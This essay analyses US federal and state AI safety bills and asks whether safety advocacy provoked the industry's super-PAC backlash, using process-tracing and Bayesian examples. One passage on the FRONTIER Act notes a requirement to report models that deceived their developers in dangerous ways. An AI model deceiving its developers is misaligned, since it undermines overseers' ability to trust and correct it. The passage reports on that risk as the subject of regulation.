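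Bullock considered the power to write rules a bigger improvement than any of the listed duties. SB 53 lets a company comply by publishing a document that covers the required topics without saying much, and he pointed to xAI's minimal framework as an example. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents. It could also have written conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, who might otherwise compete for business by being easy on the companies that pay them. He expected auditors to do this in Illinois, which has little capacity to supervise technical audits.

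He found two serious gaps. The draft didn't clearly require a company to do anything when an auditor found its precautions inadequate. It also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. The draft also depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

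### Which state laws the override would block

The override would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. States could still have regulated how people used AI, and people could still have sued over defective products. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, added that general laws on civil rights, privacy, copyright and child sexual abuse material would remain in force.

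This is close to the division that a16z had proposed, except that Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed real duties on developers.

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws but "preempt" others, such as a California law requiring summaries of training data. Roll Call noted that the text made no such distinction. Both the safety laws and the training-data law would have become unenforceable, though state attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacement for the safety laws.

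Shared enforcement was a valuable concession, because the law could still be enforced if a hostile administration ignored it. Trahan's office compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act. But the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites that act as an example of a federal minimum that states may exceed, and the draft didn't let states set stricter rules for AI development.

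The main legal question is how much else the override would have blocked. Some commentators thought it covered only the three safety laws and future laws like them. Bullock called that kind of trade "a very reasonable compromise" but doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly. Courts often look at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

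Under that approach, a state chatbot law could be blocked if companies could comply only by retraining their models, even if the law was framed as regulating use. Bullock thought the override would almost certainly block Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law and part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, but he was unsure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

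Bullock worried even more about laws that states hadn't passed yet. California, New York and Illinois adopted their safety laws within about ten months of one another, and states could do much more in three years if the risks became obvious. He concluded that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good without a narrower override.

The timing made the trade a little worse. Companies would have had up to a year after enactment to hire their first auditor. If the override took effect immediately, Illinois's audit requirement could have disappeared before a federal one replaced it.

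### Who accepted and who refused

Four other House members, two from each party, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. Its drafters argued that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Neither party's leadership appeared to support the draft.

The House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. ArentFox Schiff's client note *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers didn't expect the draft to get out of committee.

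Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action and is president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. He had accepted preemption in principle, so he presumably thought this draft offered too little in exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it because states had done far more than the draft would to protect children and consumers.

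Steinhauser's objection is reasonable if the override covered child-safety laws. If it covered only the frontier safety laws, he would have been rejecting a stronger version of those laws because the bill didn't also solve other problems.

### The dispute over the refusal

Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, criticized the safety groups for turning down what he considered unmistakable safety gains. He thought they had made two bets. The first was that they would get a better deal later, as AI became more important to voters and states passed more laws. The second was an alliance against the 2025 moratorium with labor unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never trade state authority for rules on catastrophic risk. He thought neither bet was unreasonable, but he feared the alliance was now deciding what the safety groups could accept.

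Leicht's best evidence was ARI's advertising in Massachusetts. The ads urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws but did not mention what her bill would do for safety. Leicht wrote that they linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The link had some basis, because the bill's override of state laws might have blocked some chatbot laws, but the ads gave viewers little indication that the bill explicitly spared laws on the use of AI.

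ARI also launched the campaign a few days before Trahan released the draft. It may have known roughly what the draft contained, because her willingness to consider preemption had already drawn criticism. Still, the timing suggests that ARI objected to overriding state laws more than to the details of the safety rules. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in her state were attacking the plan too.

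Leicht worried that other politicians would learn not to propose compromises on AI. Safety advocates accuse Leading the Future of the same kind of deterrence, though the safety groups' campaign was much smaller and its ads at least discussed AI policy. The campaign doesn't seem to have deterred the bill's six original backers, who all supported the revised version in July, but nobody knows how many others it deterred. Leicht thought the June draft would probably have failed whatever the safety groups did.

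The groups have a good defense for keeping the alliance. Safety advocates had needed allies to stop the 2025 attempts to block state laws, and it would have made little sense to drop them a year later for a draft that was unlikely to pass. They would have needed the same allies again if the next proposal was another moratorium.

Their bet that waiting would help is harder to judge. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July, which raised the standard that a federal bill had to beat. But waiting also has risks. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock saw this as a preview of how, without a federal law, officials would make up the rules during a crisis and the company would have no fair process for challenging them.

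### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised bill that dropped the draft's sections on education and the workforce. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported that the bill's sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new bill, sorts developers by revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. Licensed auditors assess whether the framework is adequate only for "very large" developers, which have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

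These thresholds answer some of the complaints about startups. A software company with $501 million in yearly revenue and one $120 million model would no longer need a framework if its total AI spending stayed below $1 billion. A laboratory with only $60 million in revenue would need one if it had spent $1 billion. But a laboratory that spent billions and had almost no revenue would still be exempt. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

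In other respects the bill is stricter than the draft. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, and developers would again have to report models that deceived them in dangerous ways. An auditor could lose its license if it approved a model with inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law gives anyone.

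ARI gave its verdict in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The improvement, which came within seven weeks, weakly supports the group's decision to hold out. The sponsors had released the June version to collect objections, and Trahan's office had signaled that it might strengthen the whistleblower and audit provisions, so the sponsors might have made many of the same changes without the ads.

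### The outlook after the midterms

Congress did not act on the bill before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that members had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing that fall.

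LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

The Democrats' victory makes another attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws without federal safety rules much less likely to succeed, and it should let safety advocates ask for more in exchange for blocking state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought a federal standard was possible but the patchwork of state laws would continue. Democrats still can't pass a law alone, because they need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

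Londono sees the veto threat as a chance to pass a light federal law that addresses the main worries about AI. Safety advocates have little reason to accept one that is weaker than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws stay in force if talks fail. Companies that want a single set of rules lose more from a stalemate. Trump has wanted preemption all along, so he would probably demand some form of it before signing a law that imposes serious duties on developers. Negotiators would then most likely argue over how broadly the federal law should override state laws.

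In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expects the best opportunity for a deal in Congress to come between the midterms and the next presidential primaries, which is roughly the year 2027.

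## What it would mean for safety advocacy to have provoked the response

Whether safety advocates should ask for less in the next negotiations depends partly on why the industry organized against them. If their earlier demands caused the opposition, milder demands might reduce it. If the industry would have organized anyway, the advocates would make concessions and still face much the same super PACs. The accusation that advocates provoked the industry is usually vague, but Kohler and Klaus made a fairly precise version of it when they argued that SB 1047's first draft had helped make the bill a target.

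The claim that safety advocacy provoked the industry response is causal. It means that without the advocacy, the response would not have happened, or would have come later, been smaller, or had a different target or form.

### Five things advocacy might have changed

That definition contains five separate claims, about the response's existence, timing, size, target and form. Some can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company makes delivery drones. In March, a safety group persuades a legislator to introduce a bill banning flights over schools, and the company sets up a $10 million election fund to defeat her. In May, another legislator proposes a tax on every flight. Without the school bill, the tax proposal would still have led the company to set up a fund, but of $6 million.

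| Part of the response | With the school bill | Without it | Did the safety group provoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A fund | A fund | No |
| Timing | March | May | Yes, by two months |
| Size | $10 million | $6 million | Yes, by $4 million |
| Target | Sponsor of the school bill | Sponsor of the tax | Yes |
| Form | Election ads | Election ads | No |

The safety group is entirely responsible for the choice of target, but it is not responsible for the fund's existence. So a critic who tells the group "you brought this on her" and a defender who replies "they would have started a fund anyway" are both right.

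A claim that safety advocacy caused the opposition to exist also needs a date. Almost any rich industry eventually organizes politically, so the useful question is whether AI companies would have done so by, say, the end of 2026 without that advocacy.

### When either cause would have been enough

The usual way to test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. If not, the result depends on it counterfactually. This test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the result. Suppose the school bill and the flight tax had come out on the same day, and either alone would have led the company to start its fund. The company would still have started the fund if only one had been proposed, so by this test neither caused it, even though the fund wouldn't exist if neither had been proposed.

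Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual test is still right on one practical point, that the safety group couldn't have prevented the fund by keeping quiet.

If the company would have tolerated either proposal but not both, the safety group could have prevented the fund by dropping its bill. To an observer, this looks the same as overdetermination, since in both cases an industry faces two threats and then organizes. A long list of the AI industry's other grievances therefore doesn't show that it would have organized without the safety bills, unless there is also evidence that those grievances were enough by themselves.

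### Four causes that people run together

The accusation is often just as vague about the cause. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist David Collier (2011) writes that a researcher needs some idea of what it would mean for the thing under study to be absent. Safety advocacy could be absent in at least four ways.

One comparison is with a world without the advocates or their money. Leading the Future's leaders presented the group as a counterforce to the safety movement, which suggests, if they meant it, that the movement itself alarmed them. A second comparison is with a world where the advocates sponsored different bills, perhaps something like SB 53 in 2024 instead of SB 1047. In a third, they sponsored the same bills but argued for them differently, for example with less talk of human extinction. The last is with a world without any AI regulation, including laws on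 hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes. Those laws are mostly other people's work, so if they drove the industry to organize, safety advocates provoked little of the response.

These causes have different remedies. Advocates can soften a bill or change their tone, but nobody can reasonably expect them to disband. If their funding alone was enough to alarm the industry, a milder bill would have changed little.

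### Testing a claim about a single case

We can't observe what would have happened in 2024 without SB 1047. Political scientists who study single events often use process tracing, which means checking how well each piece of evidence along a chain of events fits the competing explanations. Collier describes four tests for this evidence. The examples below apply them to the claim that the school bill led the drone company to set up its fund.

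| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The claim survives, and its rivals look somewhat weaker | Reject the claim | The company knew about the bill before it set up the fund |
| Smoking gun | Accept the claim | The claim is somewhat weaker | Board minutes record that the directors approved the fund to defeat the bill |
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | The company complained about the bill in public |
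| Doubly decisive | Accept the claim and reject its rivals | Reject the claim | Usually several pieces of evidence combined |

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, points out that a smoking gun supports one explanation without ruling out others. Even the board minutes would show only that the bill prompted the directors to create the fund, not that the tax would have failed to do so two months later. They are therefore much better evidence about the fund's target than about whether the fund would have existed without the bill.

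How much a clue proves also depends on what else the researcher knows. Collier gives the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer had been carrying a surgical knife. If carrying such a knife was extremely unusual, it shows that he meant to harm the horse, but if it was only a little odd, it is weak evidence of his intent. Similarly, an investor's first political donation, made a week after a bill's introduction, would be stronger evidence that the bill provoked him than his fiftieth would be. Mahoney adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is serious doubt about the evidence, as there usually is with evidence about people's motives.

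Side effects can also be evidence for a causal explanation. If the school bill drove the drone company to act, the company probably also hired lobbyists in other states that were considering similar bills. Those hires wouldn't be part of the chain that led to the fund, but they would make the explanation more believable.

### What a founder's statement is worth

Blatter's *Taking terminology and timing seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing. Suppose the founder of a super PAC says that a particular bill made him organize. This sounds like a confession, but he has good reasons to say it even if it isn't true, because it makes his group look like it is acting in self-defense, warns off other legislators, and gives donors an enemy.

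Bayes' rule shows how much to allow for this. Let H be the claim that he wouldn't have organized that year without the bill, and E the fact that he says so. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose H looked 40% likely before he spoke. If H is true, there is an 80% chance that he would say so. If it is false, there is still a 50% chance that he would say it is true, because he has other motives. His statement then raises the probability of H to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.30), or about 52%, an increase of only 12 points. If he had nothing to gain and would have made a false statement only 10% of the time, the probability would have risen to 84%.

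Suppose researchers look for a private email, written before the launch, in which he says he'll stay out of politics unless the bill passes committee. They think they would have a 30% chance of finding one if H is true and a 3% chance if it is false, whatever he said in public. Finding one would raise the probability of H from 52% to 91%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 43%, because most people never write such an email, even when what it said would be true.

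All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they think writing them down helps scholars find exactly where they disagree. In this example, people who trust the founder and people who don't mostly disagree about whether the 50% should be 10%. The founder may also be sincere but wrong, since people often know what made them angry without knowing what they would have done without the provocation.

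### When threatened businesses organize

The 40% starting figure should be based on what happened in similar conflicts. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes*, a well-known history of American business lobbying, argues that corporations have the most political power when their economic power is threatened, according to Kirkus Reviews (1989). Consumer and environmental groups won major federal laws during the boom of the 1960s. In another review of the book, Michael Waldman described the "ferocious and well-funded response" by large companies that followed in the 1970s and 1980s.

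Regulation was probably an important cause of that response. Vogel (1983) noted in *The Power of Business in America* that Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous 75 years. In a 1979 survey he cited, many government relations staff at companies that had become more politically active named recent laws and regulations as the strongest reason. But their job was to deal with regulation, so they may have overrated its influence. Companies were also worried about profits and productivity by then, so it is hard to say whether the new laws would have provoked the response without a weak economy.

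The business groups were often older than the threat. Waterhouse's *Reviving the Voice of Business* describes how the Chamber of Commerce and the main manufacturers' association returned to broad political activism in the 1970s because they felt besieged by "anti-business" forces. UNC's *Lobbying America* says that many business leaders had previously avoided direct involvement in politics, and that some had considered it unseemly. The threat seems mostly to have changed the size and form of business politics, rather than creating it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Leading the Future's main donors organized during a boom and had never been reluctant to get involved in politics.

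Sociologists have studied the same pattern as countermovements, which are networks that care about the same issues as a social movement but make opposing demands. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) traces several of them in the United States. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* attacked pesticides in 1962, the chemical industry and its trade association ran a large publicity campaign against her findings. Carson clearly provoked that campaign, but she didn't provoke industrial public relations in general, because the oil industry had already begun a $2 million campaign to win over local residents in 1946.

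The fight over *Silent Spring* also had a lasting effect on how companies organized. E. Bruce Harrison, who had helped manage the chemical industry's reply to the book, opened an environmental public relations firm in 1973 and built a coalition of companies and labor unions that worked for decades to soften federal bills. A response can also take years to appear, so a year without opposition after a bill doesn't prove that the bill provoked nobody. Congress passed the Wilderness Act in 1964 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, but ranchers and miners in the West didn't begin their "Sagebrush Rebellion" against federal land rules until 1979.

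Histories like these have a bias, because scholars rarely write about industries that accepted a law without opposing it. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) partly avoids this bias by including countries where no opposition appeared. The study covered up to 164 countries from 1990 to 2018 and recorded whether each had ever had a nonprofit organization that opposed action on climate change. The predicted probability of having one was about 50% in countries with the strongest commitments to environmental protection and under 20% in those with the weakest. Countries that earned more from oil were, if anything, less likely to have such a group.

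This supports the idea that policy provokes opposition, but it doesn't show whether environmental groups or climate laws provoked it. The number of each predicted opposition, and the study didn't test them against each other. It also left out companies, which matter most in the AI case. And it dated many organizations by when they were founded, although some, like the American Petroleum Institute (1919), long predate the climate debate. Climate policy can't have caused those groups to form, only to change what they opposed.

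Money affects how large a response gets and how long it lasts. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), a mathematical model of how industries lobby regulatory agencies, predicts that an industry will lobby less when a proposed rule is closer to what the industry wants or when lobbying is more expensive. If legislatures work similarly, a strict bill should draw more opposition than a mild one, and a rich industry should fight the same bill harder than a poor one. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, which followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups, found that both sides grew during policy fights and that the side with steadier income kept growing for longer. Advocates might therefore provoke opponents into starting an organization without being responsible for its survival.

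Without evidence specific to AI, it is still reasonable to expect that a serious threat of regulation made the industry's political operation larger and influenced whom it attacked. There is much less reason to assume that companies this rich would otherwise have stayed out of politics.

### Provocation and blame

Carson could have avoided the chemical industry's campaign by not publishing her book, but few people now think she should have withheld it. The industry failed to discredit her research, and the government eventually banned DDT, the best known of the pesticides she wrote about. A correct policy can provoke a furious response because it would stop a company from doing something profitable and harmful.

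Blaming safety advocates requires showing that they provoked the industry, that a different bill or tone would have achieved about as much safety with less opposition, and that the advocates had good reason to know this at the time. Even if the industry would have organized without the bill, that does not excuse writing it badly.

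## The argument that safety advocacy provoked the response

Some of the best evidence that safety advocates provoked the AI industry comes from the people who organized against them. Several of those people have said in public that they were reacting to the safety movement. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. The organizers say they were reacting to safety advocates.
2. They came together over SB 1047 and stayed together afterward.
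3. Their super PAC first attacked the author of a catastrophic-risk bill.
4. Some of their actions make sense only as a response to safety groups.
5. Safety advocacy therefore provoked the response.

People who make this argument often add that the advocates should have asked for less or been quieter, but that could be false even if safety advocacy did provoke the response.

### The organizers' own accounts

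Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, gave the clearest account of this argument in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast the firm posted in September 2025. He said that he and Matt Perault had jobs because "we are playing catch up." He meant catching up with effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of AI safety. He said they had spent ten years and large sums teaching think tanks and nonprofits to fear AI, and that their spending far exceeded the industry's. He gave no figures, and a fair comparison would have to separate lobbying from research grants.

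Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had said much the same in August 2024, when he discussed the bill with his colleague Sriram Krishnan in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Casado blamed a "funding apparatus" of billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz, though he thought the advocates sincerely believed in the danger. Krishnan said Casado had made opposing the bill "his personal mission."

In a statement in Fortune (2025), Leading the Future's leaders said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down. They didn't name it, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of the group's stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices in the technology world.

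All of these people had reasons to say this even if it wasn't true. Casado, for example, said that several private companies he worked with would soon be doing $100 million training runs, so SB 1047 threatened his own business.

Still, the accounts have some value as evidence. Casado told his version a year before Leading the Future existed, so nobody invented the story to raise money for it. McCune's version is a bit embarrassing, since he admits that his side started late and organized badly.

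A bigger problem for this argument is that McCune and Perault named many other causes. McCune cited AI company executives who frightened the Senate in the fall of 2023, and then President Biden's executive order on AI. Perault added the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with a few large companies without including startups. McCune also recalled a meeting in which powerful Biden officials predicted that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI, and he mentioned the administration's treatment of crypto. He said that all of this had led the firm to hire Perault and build its policy team.

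McCune would trace several of these events to the effective altruists, and he may be partly right. Casado likewise credited the executive order to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom he counted among the movement's funders. But safety advocates had nothing to do with the crackdown on crypto, and executives testifying about their own products aren't an advocacy movement. McCune's account makes the advocates one important cause among several, and it doesn't show that the firm would have stayed out of AI policy without them.

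McCune said that after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, people kept telling the firm that the industry "was just not organized well enough." The firm then spent months working out what it needed, and he described its donation to the super PAC Leading the Future as part of the answer. He blamed the moratorium's defeat partly on the "doomer crowd or the safety crowd" and the allies they had recruited.

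If that is right, the donation was mostly a response to advocates defending state laws against the federal moratorium, and less to their asking for SB 1047. That hardly seems like provocation, since the moratorium's supporters had started the fight. McCune probably also gives the safety groups too much credit, because many state attorneys general and Republican governors had opposed the moratorium too.

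Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI president defends Trump donations, refuses to comment on ICE*, he explained the donations to Wired by presenting himself as an apolitical founder who wanted government support for AI at a time of bad press. A donor with that aim might have given the money even if nobody had proposed a safety bill.

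### From SB 1047 to the White House

The policy writer Leicht traced the later conflict to SB 1047 in *The Night Before Preemption*, written during the defense-bill fight of late 2025. He argued that an unlikely opposition had "assembled and stuck together" over SB 1047, and that many of the most influential people in AI policy had become prominent during that earlier dispute. The later careers of SB 1047's opponents only partly support his account.

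| Opponent of SB 1047 | What came next |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Its founders became the largest donors to Leading the Future; a group it backs opposed the RAISE Act and the Illinois safety bill |
| Sriram Krishnan | Trump named him a senior White House adviser on AI policy in December 2024 |
| Meta | Set up its own super PACs for state elections |
| OpenAI | Its president funded Leading the Future, but the company endorsed the Illinois bill |
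| Fei-Fei Li | Helped lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53 |

Krishnan is the clearest link between the fight in Sacramento and federal policy. He told his listeners that SB 1047 would harm startups, and within months he was advising Trump, who later tried to override state AI laws. Trump also appointed Marc Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

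SB 1047 may have had little to do with either appointment. According to the same article, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given millions to a super PAC supporting Trump in 2024, which is a more obvious way to gain influence in Washington than fighting a state bill. David Sacks is an even weaker example, because his White House job covered crypto as well as AI, and he would have been a plausible choice even without the bill.

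The dates also weaken the argument. Nearly a year passed between the veto and the launch of Leading the Future, and during that time Trump won an election and the moratorium failed. Some of the opposition began before the fight over the veto. By the spring of 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz were already lobbying Congress against strict rules for frontier models.

SB 1047 still mattered, but it more plausibly helped an existing opposition organize than created one. The bill gave people with similar interests a reason to work together, and in fighting it they learned which arguments persuaded Democrats. Krishnan probably arrived at the White House with firmer views on state safety laws because he had spent the summer arguing about one.

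### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores before any other candidate, and its first ad criticized him over the RAISE Act. If the group had only wanted to elect friendly members of Congress, it could have chosen from hundreds of other races.

Bores was also a convenient target for a new super PAC that wanted legislators to notice it. He was running in New York, one of the group's first four states, and a race in Manhattan was bound to attract reporters. If the group had chosen its targets only by their safety bills, one would expect it to have opposed Scott Wiener too.

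The group did not attack Micah Lasher, a candidate in the same race who had only co-sponsored the RAISE Act, even though attacking him would have brought much the same publicity. This helps to answer the objection. But Lasher was also the favorite and may have looked harder to beat.

Leicht called the choice "somewhat puzzling" because it gave Bores free national coverage and let him pose as a defender of citizens against big tech. He also thought it made the group look unwilling to compromise, since people generally saw Bores and his bill as moderate. The bill still banned unsafe releases at that point, so its opponents wouldn't have called it moderate. But if Leicht is right about the bill's reputation, advocates can't rely on being seen as moderate to protect them from industry attacks.

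Leading the Future was less consistent in its choices in 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Its nonprofit endorsed the Illinois safety bill after legislators passed it.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that these changes followed OpenAI's change of position, while the a16z-backed American Innovators Network kept opposing the same bills. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the super PAC. The head of the super PAC's nonprofit described OpenAI as one of his funders, though OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. The network's backers probably never shared a single motive, and safety advocates may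 have provoked some of them much more than others.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Nathan Calvin's dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin worked for Encode, a safety group with three full-time employees that was trying to get SB 53 passed. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI wanted all of his private communications about the bill. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that the company asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its documents on SB 1047.

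OpenAI said the subpoenas were about Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that having a sheriff serve the papers was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

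The list of subpoena recipients mostly supports OpenAI's explanation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits, all critics of OpenAI, and traced every subpoena to the Musk case. One went to the San Francisco Foundation, which wanted the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets during the restructuring. Another went to the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog that had organized an open letter on the same subject. The subpoenas could therefore have had a purpose other than punishing people for supporting safety laws.

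But the lawsuit doesn't explain the requests about legislation very well. OpenAI could have asked who funded Encode without requesting everything Encode had written about SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how even the funding question was relevant. A judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was demanding.

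OpenAI also had more at stake in SB 53 than Kwon's denial suggests. It had urged California to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's voluntary code. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, called the subpoenas "paranoid lawfare" and thought the requests about SB 53 made them much worse than first reported.

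The most likely explanation is that OpenAI subpoenaed these groups because of the lawsuit and used the opportunity to find out about their lobbying. In that case, the groups' work on safety bills affected what OpenAI demanded, but OpenAI might have subpoenaed them even without that work.

### Sacks and Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

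A week later, Amodei answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He said hurting startups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but didn't think the country could wait for Congress.

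Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the "frenzy." Legislators introduced more than a thousand state AI bills in 2025, mostly on subjects like deepfakes and government use of AI that had little to do with the company. His mistake may help explain why the administration tried to block so many kinds of state law. An official who blames the safety movement for all of them might try to override them all, including the many it had nothing to do with. The leaked draft of Trump's executive order criticized SB 53 by name, which fits this explanation.

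Sacks may have had other reasons to attack Anthropic. In his statement, Amodei also defended the company's opposition to selling advanced chips to China and rejected the claim that its models were more politically biased than other companies' models. Anthropic's position on chips would have annoyed the administration even if the company had never supported a state law.

The quarrel also continued after SB 53. In July 2026, Anthropic declined to sign a letter organized by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of open-weight models. Sacks again accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei said he didn't want to ban open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

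The following month Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, warned that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI," with long queues of models waiting for approval. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

Sacks made the same charge in three different disputes, so he was probably reacting to Anthropic's influence in general as much as to any one bill. Anthropic is a company with a commercial interest, and many nonprofits that support safety laws have no control over what it says, so it would be unfair to blame the whole movement for Sacks's anger.

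### Campaigns against “doomers”

When Leading the Future launched its nonprofit, Build American AI, its leaders promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups," according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leicht reported that the network called one major safety organization "the Germans" because of an inaccurate location label on X.

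In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts, Transformer reported. In *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT alleges that the super PAC Leading the Future ran a fake activist account called "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence. QuitGPT is campaigning against the super PAC, so its allegation needs more proof than the admission about the vendor does.

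This behavior is plainly directed at safety advocates, but the reason could be simpler than provocation. Companies campaigning to override state laws need an opponent, and "doomers" are easier to ridicule than parents or state attorneys general. The industry might have run much the same campaign against someone else.

Nobody could have mocked the safety groups or subpoenaed Encode if the groups hadn't existed, so their advocacy did affect whom the industry attacked. But this is weak evidence that the industry would have spent nothing on opposing the laws without that advocacy.

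### Whether the advocates should have held back

The industry's response hurt the safety side in several ways. Bores lost his race, and safety donors spent $13.2 million trying to help him win. New York weakened his bill before it took effect. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more, but the Midas Project, which had brought in less than $75,000 in a year, couldn't buy legal insurance after it was subpoenaed. At least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

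Still, California, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws. SB 1047 failed, but the working group that followed its veto helped shape California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois borrowed from. Without SB 1047, the bill said to have provoked the industry, these laws might have come later or not at all.

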